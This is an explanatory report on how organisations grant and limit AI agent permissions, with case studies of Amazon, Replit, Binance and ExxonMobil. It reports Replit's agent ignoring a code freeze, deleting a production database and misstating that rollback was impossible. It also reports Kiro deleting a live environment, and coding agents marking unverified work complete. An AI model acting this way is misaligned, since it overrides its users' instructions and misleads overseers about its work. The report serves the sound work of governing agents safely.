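# How organisations decide which tasks an AI agent may perform

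## What it means to decide what an agent may do

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. It can edit files, query databases, send messages and make payments. A chatbot that only writes text leaves any action to its reader. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published with partner agencies abroad, attributes this difference to the agent's connection with other software, which lets it act without a person in between.

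An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's consent and which are prohibited. It can do this by accepting the product's default settings, or it can record the decision, name the person who made it, and keep a function switched off until somebody has produced evidence that the agent handles it safely.

The cases below come from companies, a government technology agency, a state regulator, AI laboratories and lawmakers. Some part of each decision is public: who made it, how they classed the task, what evidence they wanted, or what they did when the evidence fell short. This skews the sample, because an organisation with no procedure has nothing to publish unless something goes wrong.

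### What an agent is able to do

There is no universally accepted definition of "agent", as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but the parts are fairly standard. A model does the planning, and plain-language instructions set its role and behaviour. Tools connect the agent to other systems, and each tool's access rights determine whether the agent can only read data in those systems or also change it.

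IMDA sorts these under two headings, action space and autonomy. An agent's action space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and access rights. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person steps in. The two vary independently. In IMDA's illustration, one software-engineering agent can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot write anything, while another can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step. It is hard to say which is riskier without knowing what is in the files. A computer-use agent, which operates a screen and keyboard as a person would, has the widest action space because it doesn't need a separate tool for each job.

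Access rights constrain an agent more strongly than instructions do. An agent told not to issue refunds can still issue them if it has access to the refund tool. It may do so by mistake or because of prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in an email or web page and the agent treats it as an instruction. Without access to the tool, the agent cannot issue refunds, whatever instructions it receives. IMDA therefore recommends fixed technical limits over written instructions wherever the organisation can define the limit in advance.

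The usual rule for setting those limits is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has the current documentation may not need a general web search. IMDA adds, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Least privilege is hard to apply to agents, though, because organisations often want an agent for work whose steps they cannot list beforehand, and without that list the minimum access is unclear. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose this to the public as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One partial answer is to limit what the agent can access and do without specifying its steps. At Terminal 3, a Hong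 Kong data-privacy company whose payroll agent IMDA describes, the human resources director issues the agent a new digital credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can access and the largest total it can transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

### Capability and permission

Capability is what an agent is technically able to do, while permission is what the organisation authorises it to do in a given deployment. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for autonomous robots, treats capability as a property of the machine and permission as dependent on the setting, so a robot that can administer medication is not automatically authorised to do so in a clinic. The distinction is familiar from human workplaces, where a capable employee may still need sign-off, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues point out in *Separating Capability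 from Permission* (2026).

ASD (2026) relayed Australian press reports from that August about an AI assistant that made changes in a gym's booking system, without approval, to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had wanted a booking, and nobody had authorised the agent to remove other customers, but the system allowed it to.

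Access rights alone do not settle whether an agent should be allowed to act. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent can have both the skill and valid credentials when the evidence about its behaviour, or the conditions it is working in, no longer justify letting it act.

People also use "capability" to mean a function that someone switches on. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* uses it this way when it passes on the advice to deploy capabilities progressively. In computer security, the word has an older sense that is nearly the reverse of the one above. There, a capability is an unforgeable token that grants its holder specific permissions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits this usage to Dennis and Van Horn. The phrase "capability decision" relies on the switched-on sense.

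### What the decision contains

A capability decision is a recorded decision to permit, permit with conditions, or prohibit a kind of action by an agent. The record must describe the action precisely enough for two readers to agree on whether a given case is included, for example "refunds of up to $50 to the original card" rather than "handles refunds". It also includes the conditions, such as a spending cap, and a risk tier, which is a class based on likely harm that determines how much control and proof the action needs. It cites the evidence and the threshold the evidence had to meet, and lists the events that will reopen the decision. A named person signs the record to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a template for this record.

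An evidence gate is a rule that keeps a capability off or supervised until someone produces the required evidence and the responsible person accepts it. The rule specifies the capability, the evidence, the threshold, the person who judges, and the restrictions that apply in the meantime. Such gates are older than AI agents. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) cites work from 1990 on stage gates, where reviewers assess a proposal and its evidence, and their decision controls the next step. An agent's approval must also be reversible, because the agent and its surroundings keep changing after it passes the gate. *Soei* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding agents, proposes that autonomy should lapse automatically when the evidence for it degrades.

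The evidence a gate requires matters more than whether a gate exists. *Soei* examined 45 real working sessions with coding agents and found that more than half of the to-do items that agents had edited files for and marked complete lacked proof such as a test or a build. An agent's own report that it has finished is therefore weak evidence. The software that sorted checked work from unchecked work also made mistakes. An audit found that 29 of 30 "verified" labels and 25 of 30 "unverified" labels were correct. *Soei* sets 95% precision as the minimum for gate decisions. The "verified" labels meet this minimum at 96.7%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as low as about 83%.

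*ARC* calls for more evidence at each higher level of autonomy: more supervised hours, fewer human interventions and more reliable fallbacks.

IMDA suggests that organisations define in advance what would lead them to reopen a decision, such as a new model or modified tool, a change in the business, odd or declining performance, or new legal requirements. A decision may need reopening even when the agent has not changed. In Shajari's example, a firm tests a trading agent under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity, and authorises it to trade alone. Then a severe disruption hits the market. The model, strategy and credentials are the same, but the tests no longer reflect market conditions, so the firm has reason to restrict the agent to smaller positions, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only.

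### Likelihood and impact

ASD (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks, which requires a way to tell which tasks are low-risk. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood (how probable it is that something goes wrong) and impact (how bad it would be if it did).

IMDA starts its assessment of impact with how much error the task tolerates, because a wrong financial transaction does more damage than a poor summary of an internal meeting. Access to sensitive data raises the impact, especially if the agent's memory persists between sessions. A wide choice of actions also raises it, as does write access, since an agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it. Impact also depends on reversibility, meaning whether the organisation can undo an action's effect and how easily. An agent can rebook a meeting it booked wrongly, but nobody can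 recall an email from a customer's inbox, and some actions, such as entering into a contract, create obligations that continue after the mistake.

The likelihood of something going wrong rises with an agent's autonomy, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one following a set procedure. It also rises with the complexity of the task and of the system, particularly where several agents hand work to one another. An agent from an outside supplier adds risk to the extent that the organisation cannot see or control what it does.

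IMDA lists exposure to outside systems as a factor in both the likelihood and the severity of harm. An agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter text planted by an attacker, and an agent that can send data to third parties can do more harm after encountering it.

The factors on the list have no weights, so two competent teams could score the same agent and put it in different tiers. The companies Dayos, MSD and OCBC, whose methods IMDA reproduces, each sort their tasks differently. Separating likelihood from impact does help a team match a control to a problem. A stricter procedure only makes a wrong payment less likely, and a payment cap only limits its size.

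### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop deploys a customer-service agent that can read orders, draft replies, refund small sums, refund large sums and close accounts. These actions have too little in common for a single verdict on the agent to be useful, so the shop sorts them into three categories. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) likewise advises businesses against a simple allowed-or-not-allowed model. A permitted action is one the agent may take alone, within limits that its tools enforce. A conditional action needs something further each time, usually a person's approval. A prohibited action is one the agent may not take at all.

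| Action | What drives the risk | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Personal data, but read-only | Permitted | Only the orders of the customer who wrote in |
| Draft replies | Errors are easy to fix before sending | Permitted | Staff send the message; the agent has no tool for it |
| Refund up to $50 | Money leaves and is hard to recover; small loss | Conditional | A staff member approves each refund |
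| Refund over $50 | Same error, larger loss; attractive to fraudsters | Conditional | A supervisor approves each refund with the order history in view |
| Close accounts | The customer may lose records and credit for good | Prohibited | The agent has no tool for it |

Small refunds are the natural candidate to move from conditional to permitted. The head of customer service, who will sign off on the change, requires 299 consecutive proposals without a wrong refund first. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, the chance of a clean run that long would be 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%, so it would be decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. At a 1% error rate, a thousand small refunds would include about ten wrong ones and cost the shop at most about $500. The same error rate would cost about $6,000 on a thousand large refunds, which average $600 each, so the same evidence is not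 enough to permit those.

If the agent gets the 180th proposal wrong, the shop keeps requiring approval and has to find the cause before it starts counting again. If the shop only restarted the count after each error, an agent with a 1% error rate would eventually produce a clean run of 299 by luck.

A bigger problem with the arithmetic is that it treats errors as independent accidents. A customer who finds a phrase that tricks the agent into paying will use it again and tell others. Ordinary cases reveal almost nothing about this risk, so the gate needs a separate test in which staff write emails with planted instructions and see whether the agent obeys. The refund tool also needs a daily cap on total refunds in case the test misses something. The organisation would reconsider its decision after a new model version, a change in refund policy or a cluster of refunds to newly opened accounts.

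### A kind of action and a single action

Each decision in the table covers a kind of action, and the shop makes it before deployment, with time to think. A supervisor who approves a $340 refund, by contrast, judges a single case under an existing rule while the agent waits, and her approval does not extend to the next refund. IMDA recommends reserving such approvals for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions.

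In practice, approving a single action and setting a general permission can overlap. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, reads files without asking by default but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, can be permanent for a project or for that command. A developer can therefore make a standing decision about a kind of action with one click, quite possibly without noticing, and with no risk tier or evidence to support it. As a safeguard, Tencent's system can demand fresh approval when a later command resembles an approved one but adds something suspicious, such as writing an unexpected file.

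A single approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. Shajari describes an authorised trading order that is still waiting in a queue when new evidence leads to a lower trading limit. Shajari's design numbers each version of the agent's authority, and a checkpoint at execution rejects any order that has an old number.

People who approve hundreds of requests get tired, and they come to trust a system that has usually been right. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate may mean that they are approving requests without checking them. It may equally mean that the agent is good. This is a problem for the invented shop, because its whole case for dropping approval on small refunds rests on staff finding nothing to correct. The shop could separate the two explanations by having staff decide on each refund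 before they see what the agent proposed.

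## Amazon and Replit: incidents that led to new limits on coding agents

Unlike the invented shop, which sorted its agent's actions before switching the agent on, Amazon and Replit, which sells a platform for building software with AI, tightened their controls only after something had broken. Their agents were coding agents, which write and change software and often run commands on the computers that host it. The riskiest access for such an agent is to production, the live systems and data that customers use. Engineers normally experiment on separate development copies.

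### The deletion at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

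The December outage was small. Amazon replied that it affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the other outage happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree about the cause. Amazon says it was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The engineer was using a role (a bundle of access rights) with broader permissions than expected, and Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. It also reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

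These accounts are compatible. The engineer's role was too broad, and Kiro could do whatever the role allowed. flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on a security blog, objects that the access was never "misconfigured", because AWS gave it to its tools by design. That is half right, since AWS could have misconfigured the role while intending the agent to inherit it. But correcting one role doesn't stop Kiro from inheriting engineers' permissions, so an engineer who is legitimately allowed to delete a live environment would still pass that permission on to Kiro.

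Kiro's default setting of requiring approval doesn't support Amazon's argument either. An engineer must have approved the deletion, or somebody had configured Kiro to act without approval. Amazon did not specify which in its statement. In both cases, the decision was left to the people who were trying to get the problem fixed.

A recorded rule could have changed the outcome if it had required a second person to approve the deletion of any live environment, regardless of who or what proposed it, and if the system had enforced it. AWS has since introduced something close to this, mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague reviews only the granting of access, Kiro can still choose to delete an environment later, whereas a review of each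 destructive change would let a colleague see the words "delete and recreate" beforehand and ask how long the service will be down.

An evidence gate is a less certain remedy. Trials on a copy of Cost Explorer might have shown that Kiro sometimes repairs a system by rebuilding it. But if Kiro rarely does this, a few dozen trials could have missed it.

Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment, but it is doubtful that an experienced one would have chosen that repair for a live service. Still, a couple of incidents cannot establish an error rate for engineers or AI tools. The Decoder finds it awkward for Amazon that the safeguards came only afterwards. This seems to be weak evidence against Amazon's explanation,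 because a company that sincerely blamed its access controls would also tighten them.

### Retail outages and a disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. One of them prevented shoppers from checking out or viewing account information and prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises Financial Times and CNBC reporting based on internal documents. A document prepared for a follow-up meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

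Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's error affect more than it should have.

If Amazon's account is right, tighter permissions for the agent would not have prevented this outage, because the tool gave advice and a person with the authority to make the change made it. Even an agent with read-only access can cause harm if someone trusts its bad advice and acts on it in a live system. A colleague quoting the same old wiki page could have caused the same outage. An evidence requirement would therefore be useful if it applied to the change, so that before altering a critical system, the engineer had to confirm that the instructions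 were current and try the change on a small part of the system.

Press reports describe two different rules that Amazon adopted in response. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relays Financial Times reporting, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need this sign-off.

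The other rule depends on which system a change affects. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary restrictions on about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers and include ordering and payments. The restrictions add what the internal documents call "controlled friction" to software changes while Amazon strengthens its longer-term safeguards.

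Sorting changes by system looks like the better design. It sets risk tiers by impact and avoids arguments about how much help from an AI tool makes a change "AI-assisted". The engineer who followed the wiki advice might not have thought the label applied. Requiring sign-off for all AI-assisted work would also send senior engineers so many routine requests that they would tire of reviewing them. The reset's weakness is that it lasts a fixed ninety days. Its end will depend on evidence only if Amazon states what the new safeguards must achieve before the added friction is removed.

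### Replit's unenforced code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with Replit's agent. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent kept making changes and deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr says the agent had received repeated instructions to stop, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

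When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and had violated an instruction to wait for human approval, Fortune (2025) reports. This reply is poor evidence of what caused the earlier commands, because a model generates such text in answer to a question. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. The rollback worked and he recovered the data, but a customer who believed the agent might have given up on it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget.

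The incident was possible because Replit applications at that time used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr admits that it had never imagined that the two shared a database, and says that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Lemkin therefore had no way to enforce his clear prohibition. Replit did, but its product still gave the agent write access to live data.

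A technical block on the agent's writing to production would have changed the outcome. A very simple test would have shown that the block was needed. Before loading any real records, Lemkin could have asked the agent to add a dummy entry in development and then checked whether it appeared in the live application.

The access was dangerous whoever had it. A human contractor could have wiped the database too, since people do sometimes run commands on the wrong one. But Lemkin was also relying on the agent to obey his instruction to change nothing, and a person who had read that instruction eleven times would probably have stopped running commands.

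Within days, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss the work without risking their code. The agent also gained access to Replit's documentation. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the database separation was at first a beta feature, due to reach all users within weeks, and that Lemkin was to receive compensation. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

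According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most applications it can read live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect the production database indirectly, because it can add or delete tables and columns in the development database, and publishing the application carries those changes over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy of production, and applies them only after the user approves. Renaming a column deletes its data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. These safeguards depend on the user, who may not be an engineer, understanding the warning.

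### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its internal AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies the accusation. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, which traces the attack to June, when an engineer on the team that maintains Binance's wallet systems downloaded tampered software while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance replaced the device and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, fake recruiters persuaded another employee to download a malicious coding assignment.

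On October 20 the attackers used that employee's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One machine had permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs ready to run. Nine days later, the attackers used one wallet developer's stolen credentials on the other's computer to launch the theft, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026).

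Kiro and Replit's agent did damage while working for their own users, whereas at Binance outsiders turned the company's internal AI against it. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considered this the new part of the attack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, a summary of a Jerusalem Post article. Segal said the rest, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions, did not require a language model. An attacker who hijacks a human employee's account can do much the same.

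Binance has described the tool's part in the attack only broadly, so we can't be sure what would have stopped it. If the tool could run commands on other employees' machines, requiring each machine's owner to consent would have blocked that route. The case for restricting the deployment permission is stronger. Requiring a second person to approve any new container with access to the wallet systems would have made it harder to take money with the stolen credentials, though attackers who already controlled several machines might have obtained that approval too. The June break-in was also a good reason for re-authorisation, which means deciding again what the wallet team and its tools could access, because the attackers now knew whom to target.

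Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls and is bringing in outside experts to review the incident, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). It is keeping some of its new measures private to avoid helping attackers.

### Should an agent inherit its user's permissions?

The simplest rule is to give an agent the same access as its user. The organisation then has no second set of permissions to maintain, and it is clear who answers for the agent's actions. Amazon's defence of Kiro fits this view, in which a role that allows something dangerous should be fixed whichever tool the engineer uses.

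Letting an agent inherit its user's permissions also satisfies IMDA's rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more access than they have. That limit might have helped Binance, but only if the employee whose computer the attackers controlled had no rights over colleagues' machines. In that case, a tool confined to the employee's rights could not have given the attackers access to those machines.

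A ceiling only sets the most access an agent may have, but an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions gets all of them. Engineers often have broad access for rare emergencies, and their employers trust them not to use it otherwise. Some also have access that nobody meant to give them, as the engineer at AWS did. This unintended access can go unused for years because the engineer doesn't know about it or has no reason to try it, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task may well try it.

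An agent that inherits an engineer's access rights does not inherit the restraints on how the engineer uses them. The engineer knows that customers depend on a service, and expects to explain an outage to a manager. Some organisations also require two people for a risky change, and an agent working with an engineer's rights should not count as the second person.

Even if Amazon is right that AI tools are no more likely than people to make mistakes, an agent can also cause more outages because it makes more changes. Suppose that one live change in 10,000 causes a serious outage, whoever makes it. An engineer who makes 20 changes a week would cause an outage about once in ten years. An agent with the same access that makes 200 changes a week would cause one about once a year. The organisation may accept that in return for ten times the work, but the risk is greater than the one it accepted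 when it gave the engineer access.

The best argument for letting an agent inherit its user's permissions is that separate permissions are tedious to design. If they are too narrow, people will also get round them by running the agent's proposed commands themselves, with their own access. Amazon's wiki incident shows that an agent's permissions matter little once a person carries out its advice.

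Replit's current rules suggest a reasonable compromise. A user can turn on editing and change live data by hand, but the agent working for that user cannot. Replit only had to identify an action where a mistake could do serious damage and withhold it from the agent. The agent's other access can match the user's more closely, provided somebody has checked that the user's own access is right.

SaaStr would go further by starting agents with minimal permissions and adding more as they prove reliable. It would also allow access to production only with explicit, temporary authorisation and a full log. Under such a rule at AWS, the engineer could have kept the right to delete an environment, but Kiro would have needed separate permission for that one deletion.

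## ExxonMobil: permitting less than an agent can do

Reviewers at the oil company ExxonMobil first establish the most autonomy an agent could technically handle, then reduce what it may do until they find the risk acceptable. SaaStr, by contrast, would start an agent with minimal access and add more. Zheng and colleagues, who all work for ExxonMobil, described the company's procedure in July 2026 and applied it to two systems that ExxonMobil already uses.

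ExxonMobil had been reviewing AI projects for two years, with an intake process, risk questionnaires, trained risk advisers and a dashboard for tracking projects. Zheng and colleagues found that the review process worked well for traditional machine learning and generative AI. But it lacked a clear definition of an agent and a structured way to decide how much autonomy an agent should have.

### Two scores for one agent

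Each system gets two scores, a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. The autonomy level is how much ExxonMobil permits the system to do on its own in a particular deployment.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | The person's role at this A level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called, using perception or simple reasoning | Carries out one bounded task when a person calls it | "Hands on": does the work, with the agent as a tool |
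| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Gives analysis and recommendations but takes no action | "Instructions on": asks, decides and acts |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes a task that a person defines | Carries out a workflow in which each action has a person's approval, is reversible or comes with a safeguard | "Eyes on": supervises |
| 4 | Turns a goal into an open-ended workflow and coordinates the tools for it | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step, even if some steps are irreversible | "Mind on": sets goals and limits, handles exceptions |
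| 5 | Runs an entire operation, monitoring it and adapting | Makes and carries out decisions under delegated authority | "Mind off": sets policy beforehand |

The capability levels depend on behaviour rather than on any particular model or benchmark, so they do not go out of date with each new release. A system that forecasts a market with a single statistical model is C1, and one that also weighs market sentiment and the company's internal knowledge is C2. A C3 system can analyse a dataset on request, while a C4 system asked for a market report will find the data, analyse it, draw the charts and revise the text. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable how many existing systems reach C5.

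Capability alone cannot justify permission, because much of the risk comes from the setting. The database or oil well involved determines whether anyone can check a result, undo a mistake or answer for the damage, and a better model does not change that. A more capable agent may well make fewer mistakes, which is a fair reason to permit it more, but each mistake can do more harm. *ARC* argues, for example, that a robot able to work for long periods without supervision can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

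Zheng and colleagues argue that an organisation should not permit more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. The allowed level also suggests where to look when something goes wrong. At A3, a failure is an unwanted action that a supervisor may be able to stop or reverse. At A4, the cause is more likely to be a badly specified goal or limit, so the people who wrote it bear more responsibility than anyone watching the agent run.

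### From the ceiling down

Reviewers start by rating the system's capability, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. A C3 system can get A3 at most, and a C4 system A4. They then consider a level within that ceiling, taking into account the potential impact, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. They use ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires to judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down a level and assess the risk again.

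For most applications the risk is acceptable at A1, where a person has full control. If it is not, the team has to redesign the application before the company deploys it.

Because ExxonMobil's reviewers start from the ceiling, they need a reason to go down a level, whereas a team following SaaStr's rule needs a reason to go up. With good evidence, both methods should lead to about the same permission. When there is little evidence, ExxonMobil's method will tend to leave an agent with more autonomy, unless the questionnaire treats missing evidence as a reason to refuse.

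### The data-repair agent

ExxonMobil staff use live sensor data to monitor drilling. When some of the data fails to reach the company's data platform, a system of several agents can find the gap, diagnose its cause and fill in the missing data. A supervisor agent takes requests in ordinary language and passes them to specialised sub-agents, which check data quality, read the logs of earlier jobs or look for gaps. Each sub-agent reasons for only three or four steps at a time, because language models are less reliable over more steps.

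Zheng and colleagues rate each sub-agent C3 but the whole system C4. A sub-agent can complete a task that someone else has defined, such as comparing stored data with the source. A C4 system can also turn a goal into tasks and combine the results, which this system can do only because the supervisor coordinates the sub-agents. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", without listing the tasks or their order, the supervisor has one sub-agent locate the gaps and another diagnose the cause, then arranges a repair job. The system falls short of C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

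A team that reviewed the data-repair system's parts separately could approve one that diagnoses faults and another that runs jobs without asking whether a wrong diagnosis could trigger a harmful repair. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which is unrelated to the robotics proposal of the same name, uses a simpler rule for risk. It gives a system of several agents the highest risk tier of any agent in it. Applied to capability, such a rule would have put the data-repair system at C3. The framework partly makes up for this by giving an agent a higher risk score if it supervises others.

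A C4 system could operate at A4, but ExxonMobil allows this one only A3. The main danger is an ungoverned backfill, a job that loads missing data. It can corrupt the data that later processes depend on, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing power. A person therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can intervene or reverse the agent's actions.

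The case for letting the system act at all is that staff can check its output against the source data, its chains of reasoning are short, and its repairs are reversible. But a repair is reversible in practice only if somebody notices that it went wrong. If a bad backfill goes undetected for a month, engineers may have relied on the data and other systems may have copied it. So if reversibility is the reason for granting the A3 permission, checking against the source after every repair has to be a condition of it.

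ExxonMobil also uses technical controls to keep the system from drifting up to A4. The system passes the user's identity to each tool, limits how many times an agent can repeat a loop, and keeps an audit trail that can't be altered. Passing on the user's identity can keep an agent within that user's access rights, but this isn't enough if those rights are too broad, as they were at AWS. The audit trail helps people investigate an incident but doesn't prevent one. The approval rule also needs technical enforcement, which Replit's code freeze lacked.

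Zheng and colleagues consider A2 a workable alternative, in which the system would find gaps and recommend repairs for staff to carry out. Because the scores are separate, ExxonMobil could switch between A2 and A3 without rating the system's capability again. If the means of reversing repairs failed, for example, the company could immediately withdraw the system's permission to act and restore it later.

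### The oilfield engineering assistant

Engineers in ExxonMobil's unconventional oil and gas operations review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year, including job logs and inspection records. The company's AI assistant answers questions about these reports. It can also query databases, look up operating procedures, interpret engineering drawings, track sensor readings and run physics calculations to size equipment.

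Zheng and colleagues rate ExxonMobil's system C3, with early signs of C4. Like the data-repair system, it has a supervisor and several specialised sub-agents. It falls short of C4 because its supervisor follows an established workflow and sends each question to a single specialist, rather than turning an open-ended goal into a plan for several agents.

The assistant's ceiling is A3, but ExxonMobil permits only A2. The assistant may make recommendations, but engineers make and carry out every consequential decision. Nobody can independently check its answers against known correct ones. Physical actions in an oilfield are also largely irreversible, so a wrong decision about equipment size cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well. Correct interpretation often depends on engineering judgement that is not in any document.

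Zheng and colleagues argue that a failure at A2 is a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch. But the lack of ground truth makes errors hard for the engineer to catch too. An engineer who uses the assistant to avoid reading thousands of reports may never have read the one it misinterpreted. Amazon's wiki incident raised the same problem.

ExxonMobil checks the assistant's reasoning with conventional software that always gives the same output for the same input. A physics check can reject an impossible pressure, but it will not detect a plausible misreading of an inspection note. As these checks improve, Zheng and colleagues expect to move some narrow, reversible workflows to A3. The assistant would then have different permissions for different tasks, which seems right because a single level for the whole system has to suit its most dangerous use.

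### Autonomy scales and certificates

Scales like ExxonMobil's go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank were countering a popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the levels as guidance for designing systems.

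Some of the old distinctions would still be useful to ExxonMobil. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. A3 covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that acts alone whenever the action is reversible, so an engineer can't tell from the label whether the agent may start a job overnight. Zheng and colleagues refer readers to the 1978 report for ideas on refining the boundaries.

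*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) raises two objections to such scales that apply here. One is that a rating depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the task. A driverless car that completes a set course is fully autonomous on that course but may be useless for fetching groceries. ExxonMobil deals with this by rating the whole system, though someone still has to decide what the system includes.

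The other objection is that the levels do not always rank agents by how much power they have to act. At A1 an agent may carry out a bounded task on command, while at A2 it may only advise. Moving an agent from A2 to A1 could therefore give it more power, although the procedure treats A1 as the safest setting. Reviewers could avoid this by specifying what the agent may do at A1 instead of relying on the number.

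Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays:

- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point.
- A consultant contributes expertise and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants consent for a consequential action.
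- An observer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch, but has no other influence.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as something developers choose separately from its capability. In their example, an agent with the same tools receives the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and handles it differently at each level. The roles do not match ExxonMobil's levels exactly. For example, an agent whose user is a collaborator works on its own share of the tasks, while an A2 agent takes no action. Zheng and colleagues object that the roles come without a procedure for assessing capability or the consequences of a mistake. The objection is fair, because a company could understand all five roles and still not know which to choose.

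The two schemes also differ on simple agents. Feng and colleagues allow that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, whereas ExxonMobil's ceiling lets a C1 tool run only when a person calls it. The ceiling makes sense for open-ended work, because an agent that cannot plan should not be left to pursue a goal. But it seems too strict for a basic program that restarts a failed job every night, which needs no planning and may run safely unattended for years.

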